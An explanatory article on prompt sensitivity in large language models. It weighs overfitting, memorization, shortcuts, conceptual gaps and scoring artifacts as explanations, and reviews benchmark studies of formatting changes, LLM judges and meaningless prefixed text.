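# What Prompt Sensitivity Shows About Large Language Models: Overfitting, Memorized Responses or Missing Concepts

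## What is prompt sensitivity, and what could explain it?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. A prompt is the question or instruction a person types, plus any text around it. Prompt sensitivity is a change in the model's answer caused by a change to the prompt that doesn't affect the correct answer. For example, a model might solve an arithmetic problem but get it wrong when the people in the problem have different names. In the opposite failure, a change to the prompt does alter the correct answer, but the model keeps giving the old one.

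Both failures matter to anyone who treats a test score as evidence of an ability. A child who can subtract can do it whoever owns the apples. If a model's success depends on the names in a question, the model may have learned only the test and never had the ability. The same wrong answer could also come from a marking program that missed a correct reply, bad luck, a requirement to answer without any working, or a gap in what the model has learned. These explanations lead to different expectations about the model's next answer, so experiments can tell them apart, at least sometimes.

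Definitions of prompt sensitivity differ in the standard they compare a model with. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024), a critique of using models as stand-ins for people in psychology, defines it as sensitivity to surface changes that people generally ignore or react to differently. Comparing models with people works even for opinion surveys, where no answer is correct. When a question has a right answer, it is safer to compare the model's response with that answer, because a harmless change of wording can mislead people too.

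### How a model comes to answer questions

Before a model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens. A token is a short string of characters, such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark, often including the space before it. The model receives only the sequence of tokens, so an extra space that no reader would notice can change its input.

*SoK* (Hartmann, Suri et al., 2023), a survey of what language models memorize, divides the usual training into three stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge collection of web pages, books and other documents and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. In instruction tuning, which the survey calls supervised fine-tuning, they train it on pairs of prompts and suitable responses, so that it learns to answer a question that it might otherwise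 have followed with more questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect ratings of the model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and use its predictions to steer further training. Some developers then train the model to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The result is called a reasoning model.

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate rule picks one. Some rules always pick the most probable token. Others draw at random, with a setting called temperature that controls how often unlikely tokens are picked. With random draws, the same model can answer the same prompt correctly on one run and incorrectly on another.

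Most claims about what models can do rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with an agreed way of scoring them. MGSM, for example, consists of 250 grade-school arithmetic problems, written in English and translated by hand into ten other languages. Benchmarks are usually on the public web, where developers also get text for pretraining, so test items or their answers can end up in the training data. Researchers call this contamination. It can also affect tests taken from psychology. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) points out that the exact wording of materials from studies with people is often online, and so was probably in the training data of the major models.

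### One problem, six edits

The table shows six ways to edit the problem "Maya has 12 apples. She gives 5 to Tom and then buys 3 more. How many apples does Maya have now?" The answer to the original problem is 10.

| Edit | What the model now receives | Correct answer | Kind of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra space | The original, with two spaces after "apples." | 10 | Meaning-preserving |
| Paraphrase | "Maya had 12 apples. After handing Tom 5 of them, she bought another 3. What is her total?" | 10 | Meaning-preserving |
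| New names | The original, with Ingrid for Maya and Kofi for Tom | 10 | Meaning-preserving |
| Irrelevant sentence | "Tom's sister is 9 years old." in front of the original | 10 | Meaning-preserving |
| New numbers | "Maya has 14 apples. She gives 6 to Tom and then buys 3 more..." | 11 | Meaning-changing |
| Reversed condition | "Maya has 12 apples. Tom gives her 5 and then she buys 3 more..." | 20 | Meaning-changing |

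A meaning-preserving edit changes a prompt's wording, format or irrelevant context without changing the correct answer. A meaning-changing edit gives the problem a different correct answer. The number of words changed has little to do with which kind of edit it is. A paraphrase can replace most of the words and keep the same correct answer, while changing two numbers can make the old answer wrong.

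These edits are easy to get wrong. If the sentence about Tom's sister comes right after "Maya has 12 apples", the "She" who gives away 5 apples and buys 3 may well be the sister, in which case Maya still has 12. An edit meant to change the answer can also leave it the same, for instance by altering a number that the solution never uses. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, altered one number in each of a set of MGSM problems, had another model check the results, and found that around 10% of the altered problems still had their original answer. New numbers may also make the arithmetic harder, in which case a failure may have nothing to do with the change of meaning.

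### Six explanations for one wrong answer

Suppose a model correctly answers 10 to the original problem but is marked wrong on the paraphrase. The simplest explanation is scoring error or chance. The marking program may look for the digits "10" and reject the word "ten", or the model may have happened to sample a wrong token. If so, the rewording didn't affect the model's arithmetic, and a better marking program or a few more runs would remove the difference.

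A more serious possible explanation is overfitting. A model overfits when training fits it so closely to particular examples or wordings that it does worse on equivalent ones it did not see. If nearly every apple problem in the training data ended with "How many apples does she have now?", a model might do well on that wording and badly on "What is her total?" The term describes this gap in performance without specifying how the model answers any single question.

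Stimulus-response memorization is the claim that, for an individual item, the model has learned to link a familiar input pattern to an answer, so similar input triggers that answer without the model working it out. For example, a prompt resembling "Maya, 12 apples, 5, Tom, 3 more" would trigger "10".

A shortcut is a surface cue that predicts the right answer in a dataset without the ability the dataset is meant to test. For example, the rule "subtract the number after *gives*, add the number before *more*" would solve many school problems. It solves the original problem here and the version with new numbers. It fails on the paraphrase, which contains neither word, and on the reversed condition it produces 10 because it subtracts the 5 apples that Tom handed over.

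A conceptual gap is the absence of a concept or rule that the task requires. Here the missing rule might be that a gift leaves the giver with less and the receiver with more. Such a gap should also cause errors in other problems about money, questions about who has more, and requests to spot the mistake in someone else's solution. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a pattern that Mancoridis and colleagues named "potemkin understanding" in 2025, in which a model passes one test of a concept but fails another that would be easy for any person who understood it. For example, a model defines metaphor correctly but misjudges which texts contain one.

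The last explanation is that the model has the concept, but something else stops it from applying it correctly, such as an instruction to reply with a single number and no working. Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on a given occasion. They call whatever interferes with performance an auxiliary factor.

These six explanations can overlap. Memorizing items is one way for a model to overfit. A shortcut and a conceptual gap often go together, because the model uses the shortcut in place of the concept it lacks. A model can also have memorized one problem but work out the next, so we need to identify which explanation applies to an item, or a type of item, before we can identify which applies to the model as a whole.

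Asking a model how it arrived at its answer reveals little. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* argues that people and language models are both unreliable at introspection, and that we have no complete account of how small components produce complex behaviour in either brains or models. An older method is to change the question and observe how the answer changes. It comes from a school of psychology that distrusted introspection on principle.

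### Where "stimulus-response" comes from

That school was behaviourism. Its founding statement, *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* (Watson, 1913), proposed to drop consciousness, mental states and imagery from psychology and to write the science in terms of stimulus and response. A stimulus is an event in the environment, and a response is what the organism then does. Watson thought that in a finished psychology one could predict the response from the stimulus and vice versa, though he conceded that this was a crass way to put it.

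The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* traces the idea through Ivan Pavlov, Edward Thorndike, Watson and B. F. Skinner, and describes this strand as associationism without the inner mental events. Older philosophers had explained intelligent behaviour by associations between perceptions and ideas. The behaviourists replaced perceptions with physical stimuli and ideas with overt behaviour. In the standard example, a hungry rat presses a lever while a light is on and gets food, which makes it more likely to press the lever the next time the light is on. The light is the stimulus, the press is the response, and the food reinforces the link between them.

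Animals never meet exactly the same stimulus twice, so a learned association is useful only if it spreads to similar stimuli. Researchers can measure how far it spreads. *Searching for nothing* (Pinto and Salgado, 2023) gives the example of pigeons that had learned to respond to a 1000-Hz tone for food. When experimenters played other tones, the pigeons responded at a high rate to those close to 1000 Hz and at lower rates to those further away. A curve of these response rates is called a stimulus generalization gradient. *Experiments in Discrimination* (Guttman, 1958) describes the same pattern for coloured light, where a pigeon that has learned to peck at one wavelength also pecks at others, but less often the further they are from the one it learned. The curve is usually bell-shaped, with its peak at the trained stimulus. *Olfactory Generalization in Detector Dogs* explains that a wide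 curve means the animal extends what it learned to many similar stimuli, while a steep one means it discriminates finely between them.

If a language model's memorized answers are "triggered by resemblance", the gradient implies that they should come back most reliably for prompts that look most like the original, whether or not they are still correct. The version of Maya's problem with new numbers shares far more words with the original than the paraphrase does. So a model that relies on resemblance should answer 10 more readily to the new numbers, where 10 is wrong, than to the paraphrase, where 10 is right. A model that works out the problem should answer 10 more readily to the paraphrase.

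The analogy is imperfect because tones can be ordered from low to high, while prompts have no such single order. Nobody can say in advance whether editing a name or editing a number is the larger change for a given model. Even with pigeons, a test can differ from training in ways the experimenter did not consider, as Pinto and Salgado's experiment shows. Pigeons that have learned to choose one key after a short interval and another after a long one should choose "short" when there is no interval, because zero is the shortest possible duration. In earlier studies they did so only about 60 to 80% of the time, which could mean that pigeons do not treat zero as a duration. But a light or some other stimulus had filled the intervals in those studies, so the zero trials also lacked something the birds had always seen. Pinto and Salgado trained pigeons with empty intervals, which made the zero trials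 more like the training. In one version of the task the birds then chose "short" on 91% of zero trials and 85% of two-second trials, and in the other on 81% and 87%. These differences were small enough to pass a statistical test of equivalence. The apparent lack of a concept was therefore due, at least in large part, to the unfamiliar look of the test, though the samples were small, with six birds in one version and five in the other.

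Behaviourists used "stimulus and response" to describe learned behaviour in general. As an explanation of prompt sensitivity, the phrase has a much narrower meaning, which is that the model's answer to a particular item comes from the item's resemblance to something in training.

### What "memorization" covers

Hartmann and colleagues define memorization roughly as learning that involves little generalization, and they admit that nobody has drawn a clear line between the two. Their survey sorts what models memorize into types, and the differences between three of them matter a good deal here. A model can memorize verbatim text, such as the exact words of a benchmark question and the answer printed beneath it. It can memorize facts, which may turn up in any number of wordings. It can also memorize ideas and algorithms, such as the procedure for long division. (The survey's other types are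 writing styles, properties of the training data as a whole, and the goals that developers instil in the last stages of training.)

People who say a model has "only memorized" arithmetic usually mean that it has memorized verbatim text. But a model that has memorized a procedure can also give the right answer for numbers that weren't in its training data. Similarly, a pupil who has learned long division by heart can divide new numbers, so changing the numbers won't show whether the pupil also understands division.

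A correct answer alone does not show whether a model memorized it or worked it out. Hartmann and colleagues describe a model whose training data states that A is a student of B and that B is a professor at university X. Asked where A studies, the model may say X although no document said so. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, make a similar point about counting. Many models can write out the numbers from 1 to 1000 perfectly, and probably did not need to see that exact list. They also imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both memorize a German paragraph. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words anyway, so their recitation depends less on memory.

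Ghosh and colleagues turn this thought into a measurement. A model's loss on a string of text is a number for how badly it predicts the string's tokens, so lower is better. They train one model on data that includes the string and another on the same data without it, and take the lowest loss that the second model ever reaches on the string. That is how well a model can do from knowing the language alone. Memorization begins when the first model's loss drops below this level, and its degree is

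memorization = (lowest loss without the string − loss with the string) ÷ lowest loss without the string.

With invented figures, if the best loss without the string is 0.50 and the loss with it is 0.20, the score is 0.60.

The choice of measure can reverse a result. In a simpler and more common approach, a string counts as memorized once its loss falls below some fixed level. Ghosh and colleagues trained a model on an artificial language and followed three strings, one frequent, one less frequent and one rare. By the fixed level, the model memorized the frequent string first, after 6 passes through the data, then the middle one after 10 and the rare one after 12. The order was reversed under the measure that subtracts what a model could learn from the language alone. The frequent string shares most of its grammar with other strings, so a model can predict it well without having seen it, and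 it takes longer for the model to predict it better than knowledge of the language would allow.

Memorization and overfitting can occur separately, because memorization concerns one string, while overfitting, in the sense that matters for benchmarks, concerns how the model does over a whole set of equivalent unseen items. A model can store some strings word for word while its predictions on unseen text are still improving, and Ghosh and colleagues report that this was unavoidable in their experiments. A model may also depend heavily on one style of question without being able to recite any item from its training.

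The most extreme suspicion is that a language model relies only on memory, like an approximate lookup table. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) surveys evidence from models' behaviour and from their internals, and rejects this view with some qualifications. Models do form mechanisms that go beyond reproducing common patterns. But this conclusion is about models in general, so a particular model may still have looked up a particular answer.

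### What each explanation predicts

The six explanations differ most clearly when one asks about several kinds of test at once.

| Explanation | Paraphrase | Meaning-changing edit | Unseen item | Item common in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring error or chance | Scattered failures that shrink with better scoring and repeated runs | Scattered failures, with no pull towards the old answer | Same scatter | Same scatter |
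| Overfitting | Worse as the wording moves away from the wordings in training | Little harm if the wording stays familiar | Worse than on seen items of equal difficulty | Good in its usual wording |
| Stimulus-response memorization | Right while the resemblance lasts, then failure | The old answer comes back | Failure, or the answer to a similar-looking item | Right, even if the item is hard |
| Shortcut | Failure if the paraphrase removes the cue | Right if the cue still fits, otherwise a wrong answer that the cue predicts | Right wherever the cue works | Right wherever the cue works |
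| Conceptual gap | Failures across many wordings | Failures wherever the concept is needed | Failure, along with related tasks | May be right by some other route, such as memory |
| Performance failure, concept intact | Recovery once the obstacle is gone | Recovery once the obstacle is gone, with no pull towards the old answer | Recovery once the obstacle is gone | Same pattern, perhaps milder |

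The paraphrase test is the simplest to run, but its column is the least informative because every row allows for some failures. Success on a paraphrase is also limited evidence, since a memorized answer with a wide generalization gradient will still appear after considerable rewording of the prompt.

Meaning-changing edits also differ in which explanations they can tell apart. If the condition in Maya's problem is reversed, a model that has memorized the original and one that subtracts whatever follows "gives" both answer 10. Changing the numbers instead separates the two, because the first model still answers 10 and the second answers 11, which is correct.

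The last two columns require a researcher to know what was in the training data, which developers often don't disclose. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a workaround that hides part of a benchmark question, such as one of the answer options, and asks the model to fill it in. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, leading commercial models restored the missing options far more often than chance, which suggests they had seen the questions before. Writing new items is more direct, but few studies that compare models with people have done it. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a 2025 review by Anthis and colleagues in which only one of 53 studies tested the model's predictions on novel scenarios.

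### How much one failure is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. A ratio near 1 means the result hardly helps to choose between them.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model has answered Maya's original problem correctly, and a researcher is considering three explanations: a memorized answer, a conceptual gap, and a performance failure with the concept intact. The researcher tries the paraphrase, and the model fails. The researcher then tries the new numbers, which change the correct answer from 10 to 11. The last three columns of the table give the probability of each outcome on the new numbers, given that the model failed on the paraphrase.

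| Explanation | Fails the paraphrase | New numbers: says 10 | New numbers: says 11 | New numbers: says something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized answer | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Conceptual gap | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Performance failure | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The failed paraphrase alone gives a likelihood ratio of 0.50 ÷ 0.40, or 1.25, for memorization over performance failure, and 0.50 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.83, for memorization over a conceptual gap. A researcher who began by giving each explanation a one-in-three chance would learn almost nothing from this result, because the probabilities would now be 33% for memorization, 40% for a conceptual gap and 27% for a performance failure.

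If the model then gives 10 for the new numbers, the probability of both results is 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 under memorization, 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06 under a conceptual gap, and 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 under a performance failure. Memorization is now 15 times as likely as a performance failure and 5 times as likely as a conceptual gap, and its probability rises to 79%. If the model gave 11 instead, memorization would drop to about 10% and a performance failure would be the most likely explanation, at 55%. If it gave some other number, a conceptual gap would be the most likely, at 59%.

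The two edits work well together because the correct answer stays the same after one and changes after the other, so a model that always keeps its answer, or always changes it, will get one of them wrong. It also helps a great deal that the researcher recorded which wrong answer the model gave. Marking answers only right or wrong would have grouped "10" with every other wrong answer and lost most of the difference between a memorized answer and a conceptual gap.

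The ratios would be different with other invented numbers. If a model that has the concept almost never failed on a paraphrase, one failure would be stronger evidence that a model lacks it. Ten rewordings of one problem also provide much less evidence than ten independent results, because they share the same numbers and structure.

Liu and colleagues ran a pair of tests of this kind on three reasoning models of different sizes. They used the MGSM problems that each model could solve without a reasoning trace, since it is hard to tell whether the model computed those answers silently or remembered them. They made one version of each problem with a single number changed, and another with the text reworded and reordered but every number kept. With the trace still suppressed, the largest model correctly answered 81% of the reworded English problems and gave the old answer to 32% of the English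 problems with a changed number. When it could write out its steps, it correctly answered 99% of the reworded problems and gave the old answer to 20% of the changed ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that there is some memorization but that the models largely recompute their answers.

The drop from 32% to 20% is decent evidence for that conclusion. The success on reworded problems is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rewording kept every number, and a memory that depended mainly on the numbers would still have worked. In Swahili, the smallest model looked much more like it was recalling stored answers. When it answered without a trace, it gave the old answer to 52% of the problems with a changed number and the correct answer to only 45% of the reworded ones.

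All these percentages allow the model ten attempts at each problem, which makes them hard to interpret. If one match in ten attempts is enough, as "pass@10" usually means, a model that gave the old answer on only 3.5% of attempts would show a rate of about 30%. The starting set raises a similar concern. A problem that the model solves on one attempt in ten has about a 65% chance of entering the set, and the same chance of being solved again when rerun with identical wording. The smallest model, when tested without a trace, solved 70% of the reworded English problems. Some of the apparent effect of rewording might also appear if the original problems were simply rerun.

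## How much of the measured sensitivity comes from scoring and chance?

In an early and still much-cited study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much a model's accuracy changes with colons, spaces and capital letters in the prompt. They used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and varied each prompt's layout in ways that nobody would expect to matter. One version might label the parts "Passage:" and "Answer:", while another put the labels in capitals or left out the colons. The task, the worked examples and their order stayed the same. For each task, they drew ten layouts at random and subtracted the model's worst accuracy from its best, a difference they called the spread.

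For the LLaMA-2 and Falcon models, two families of open models from 2023, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. On some tasks it was over 70 points, and for LLaMA-2-13B it reached 76. In a task about identifying the type of stereotype a passage expresses, removing two colons from the prompt raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Spreads remained large even with larger models, more worked examples or instruction tuning. If one layout beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model only 56 to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

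The size of the effect also depended on how Sclar and colleagues marked the answers, which they did in two ways. The 7.5 points come from the more forgiving method. Under the stricter one the median spread was between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. The two methods could even disagree about which layout was better. In the stereotype task, the layout with colons, which had scored 4%, scored 61% under the stricter method, and the one without them scored 33%. (The two pairs of figures may come from different models, in which case marking would not be the whole reason for the reversal.)

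### Three ways to mark an answer

Suppose Maya's problem had four options: (A) 7, (B) 10, (C) 14 and (D) 20. In log-likelihood scoring, the more forgiving of the two methods, a program reads the probability that the model assigns to each option as the next stretch of text, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. The model doesn't write anything. This always produces a valid choice, but it only measures what the model would write at one point in the text. If the prompt asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option B", a model that follows this instruction will begin with "I", so a program that compares the letters A to D at that point is comparing answers the model was very unlikely to write there.

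Rigid answer matching checks a model's written reply for a fixed pattern. In Sclar and colleagues' stricter method, the reply had to begin with the expected answer, ignoring capitalization and spacing, so "Maya has 10 apples, which is B" would count as wrong. Their models often failed this test without choosing a wrong option. For the two Falcon models, accuracy had a correlation above 0.93 with the share of replies that matched any valid option. Only some of these failures are scoring errors, where a correct answer is rejected because it comes in an unexpected form. A model that rambles and never answers has failed, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to the concept the question tests.

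The third method gives the question, the correct answer and the reply to a second language model, often called an LLM judge, which decides whether the reply means the same as the correct answer. "Ten", "10 apples" and "B" would all pass.

### The same models with a better marker

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, studied how much prompt sensitivity remains when a judge marks the answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. Four models were small and open (LLaMA-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Ministral) and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three benchmarks were multiple choice. ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA consist of school science questions, and GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which people with PhDs in the field score about 65%. The other three required free-form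 answers to questions about stories (NarrativeQA), mathematics problems (MATH) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). For the multiple-choice tests, the templates varied the instruction, the option labels and the requested answer format.

On ARC-Challenge, log-likelihood scoring put Gemma-2's accuracy anywhere between 25% and 90%, depending on the template. Blind guessing among four options would score 25%, so with the worst template the method was measuring next to nothing. The standard deviation across templates, which describes how far a typical score lies from the average, was 0.28, or 28 percentage points. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge it fell to 0.005, or half a point. (Hua and colleagues also report that the judged scores ranged over 17 points. That can't be right, because with 12 templates a range that wide forces a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. When they repeated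 the marking with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they again got about half a point.)

Scores for older models also became steadier with a judge. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.02, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. So some of the large swings reported in 2023 probably came from the scoring rather than the models, although Sclar and colleagues used different tasks and put worked examples in their prompts. On MATH, results were about as steady with the usual marking program, which already simplifies algebraic expressions and checks whether two of them are equal.

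Hua and colleagues also checked whether the models kept the same order across templates. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates give identical rankings and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The table gives the average over all pairs of templates. Its last column comes from a separate check in which people marked the answers of one model per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, usual scoring | Rank correlation, judge, same models | Rank correlation, judge, all seven models | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates |
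|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | Four models only | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | No usual method | No usual method | 0.81 | 88% |

On GPQA Diamond, the rise in correlation from 0.15 to 0.90 is misleading because the first figure covers only the four open models and the second covers all seven. For the same four models, scoring with the judge gives a correlation of 0.50, so their ranking is still rather unstable. Adding the three commercial models raises the correlation, probably because a much stronger model outscores a weak one under any template.

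For the human check, three students marked 600 answers per benchmark, covering 50 questions under each of the 12 templates. Their majority verdicts matched the judge's closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 overall, though only 0.67 on NarrativeQA. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1.

A judge is also a language model with a prompt, so its verdicts may depend on wording too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judge models two equivalent sets of instructions for choosing the better of two responses. One judge preferred the same response under both sets on 8 of 10 questions, and the other on 7. Ten questions is a tiny sample, though, and choosing the better response is more subjective than checking a reply against a known answer.

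### The questions that still change

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation and not an inherent flaw in the models. Their evidence is good for average scores and decent for rankings, but the last column of the table is a problem for their conclusion when it comes to individual questions. Across all six benchmarks, the model's answers were either right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12 on 73% of questions. On the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, and on GPQA Diamond the share was nearly half. People marked these answers, so rigid automatic scoring can't explain the changes. The 73% also includes questions that the model got wrong every time, so stability may be lower among the questions it can answer at all.

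Hua and colleagues read the same figures as a sign of stability. The two readings are in a way compatible, because flips in opposite directions cancel in an average. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's results changed on 14% of the questions while its accuracy barely moved. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and on 140 of them the model independently has a 50% chance of being right each time the template changes. The standard deviation of the number of correct answers is then √(140 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 5.9 questions, which is 0.6 percentage points. So we'd expect a steady average even if chance determined the results on one question in seven.

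*ReliableEval* (2025) found less stability. It repeatedly resampled prompts for five leading models and reported substantial sensitivity in GPT-4o and Claude-3.7-Sonnet, two of the best models of the time.

The templates may not have caused all the flips in the human check. Hua and colleagues always took the model's most probable token, which should give the same answer every time. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 1* that it often doesn't with commercial models. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each GPQA Diamond question 100 times per wording at temperature 0, which should always pick the most probable token. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o got about 47% of the questions right in most of the runs, but only about 30% right in all 100. So on about one question in six, it was usually right but sometimes wrong, even though the prompt stayed the same.

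They also compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". On one question, GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 points between the two wordings, and on another it differed by 63 points in the opposite direction. Over the whole test, the differences nearly vanished. The number of questions GPT-4o answered correctly in all 100 runs was the same under both wordings, and the share it answered correctly in most runs differed by 4 points, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o-mini showed one clearer difference, of 6.6 points in the share of questions it answered correctly in most runs.

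The gaps of 61 and 63 points top two lists of the ten largest gaps, one list for each direction. Meincke and colleagues compared 198 questions and did not correct for the number of comparisons. With that many, a few gaps will look large by chance, and the smallest on the lists, at 22 points, could be one of them. Gaps of 60 points are far too large to be due to chance, at least if the 100 runs were independent of each other, which is hard to guarantee at temperature 0.

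### Meaningless words in front of a question

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang's *The Illusion of Robustness* (July 2026) took much better account of chance. They put about 10,000 tokens of random letter strings, such as "nwz grfogdm qzdk", before benchmark questions. The strings contain no information about the question and leave its text intact, so adding them doesn't change its meaning. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Each model answered each question 20 times without the strings and 20 times with them, twice for each of ten different random texts. Another model graded each reply by its final answer, so rigid answer matching doesn't explain the results.

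For each question, let Δ be the success rate with the strings minus the success rate without them. Zhang and colleagues define two measures:

- Instability is the average size of Δ over all questions, ignoring whether it is a gain or a loss.
- Worst-tail degradation is the average loss over the worst-affected 10% of questions, where the number of questions is rounded up.

Here they are on four invented questions.

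| Question | Success without strings | Success with strings | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | +0.4 |
| 2 | 90% | 50% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Average accuracy is 60% in both conditions, so a benchmark report would show no effect. Instability is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.2. Worst-tail degradation is measured on the worst 10% of questions, which rounds up to one question out of four, so it equals the loss on question 2, which is 0.4.

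Both measures would be above zero even if the strings did nothing. If a model gets a question right half the time, two batches of 20 runs will differ by about 13 points on average through chance, and ignoring the sign stops these differences from cancelling out. Selecting the worst 10% increases the effect of chance further. To estimate this noise floor, the result expected from chance alone, Zhang and colleagues took only the runs without strings, randomly drew pretend "without" and "with" groups from them, and calculated both measures. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average from the real result. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, raw instability was 6.7 points and the noise floor was 2.1, which leaves 4.6.

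The noise floor is a rough estimate of how much of the flipping is due to chance. On MMLU-Pro, it made up between 18% and 48% of raw instability, depending on the model. The highest share was 80%, for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond, so most of the apparent effect of the strings in that case was sampling noise.

The MMLU-Pro results for all eight models, after that subtraction, are below. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

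| Model | Accuracy without strings | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
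| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest example, because its average didn't change even though its success rate on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by about 20 points. For every model, success rates on most questions hardly changed. The most improved tenth and the most degraded tenth of questions together account for 88% of the total change.

The averages sometimes shifted, though. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA Diamond when gibberish preceded the questions, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 on SimpleQA. A low instability score can also just mean that a model had few correct answers to lose. GPT-4.1's instability score was only 1.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard questions, but it got under 4% of them right to begin with.

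Worst-tail degradation is measured on the questions with the worst results, so Zhang and colleagues also used half the runs to choose those questions and the other half to measure the loss. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the loss was 29 points, slightly more than the 26 in the table, so the selection doesn't explain the large losses.

One of their examples asks GPT-5.4 to compute 22 / 2 + 9. The model's reply began with "A. 19" both with and without the strings. Without them, the model worked out in its explanation that the answer was 20 and switched to the right option. With them, it added 11 and 9 to get 19. Both prompts asked for an answer "along with a brief explanation", and the model chose an option before doing any arithmetic. These are single replies, but they show how small the difference between a right and a wrong reply can be.

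### Decisions near a threshold

Each model has its own repeatable set of affected questions, and these sets are almost unrelated. Zhang and colleagues correlated the values of Δ between every pair of models, and on MMLU-Pro the average correlation was 0.00. Noise can also push a correlation towards zero, so they correlated one half of each model's runs with the other half and got values between 0.60 and 0.87. With measurements that reliable, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would have shown up as at least 0.22.

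Even for a single model, the set of affected questions depends on what comes before the question. Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 random web pages, random tokens and earlier exam questions with their answers. The questions affected by one kind of text overlapped only partly with those affected by another (average correlation 0.37 on MMLU-Pro). As few as ten random tokens had a noticeable effect, but the changes they caused were almost unrelated to those caused by 10,000 (correlation 0.08).

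The model's uncertainty helps to predict a large change. Zhang and colleagues counted a model as uncertain about a question if it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong without any strings. GPT-5.4's success rate tended to move more on such questions, but uncertainty didn't predict whether it would rise or fall. When they measured uncertainty and the size of the change on separate runs, so that the same chance variation couldn't affect both, the correlation was a modest 0.21, though measurement noise meant it could hardly have exceeded about 0.43.

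We'd expect roughly this if the model's choice between two answers were close and the strings gave it a small push. A push that lowers a 50% chance of success to 38% would lower a 95% chance only to 92%. For this threshold account to work, the push must vary from question to question, because some success rates rise and others fall. Zhang and colleagues also simulated an equal push on all questions, but this didn't reproduce the link with uncertainty. Nobody has yet explained what determines the push on each question.

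Some questions may be fragile because they are badly written, but the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues had three models flag ambiguous or incomplete questions, and found no link between the flags and either the size or the direction of the change in GPT-5.4. In tests of social bias, however, Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025) report in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* that ambiguous items were a common source of sensitivity across advanced models. The two results may not conflict, since exam questions usually have one defensible answer, unlike many questions about social groups.

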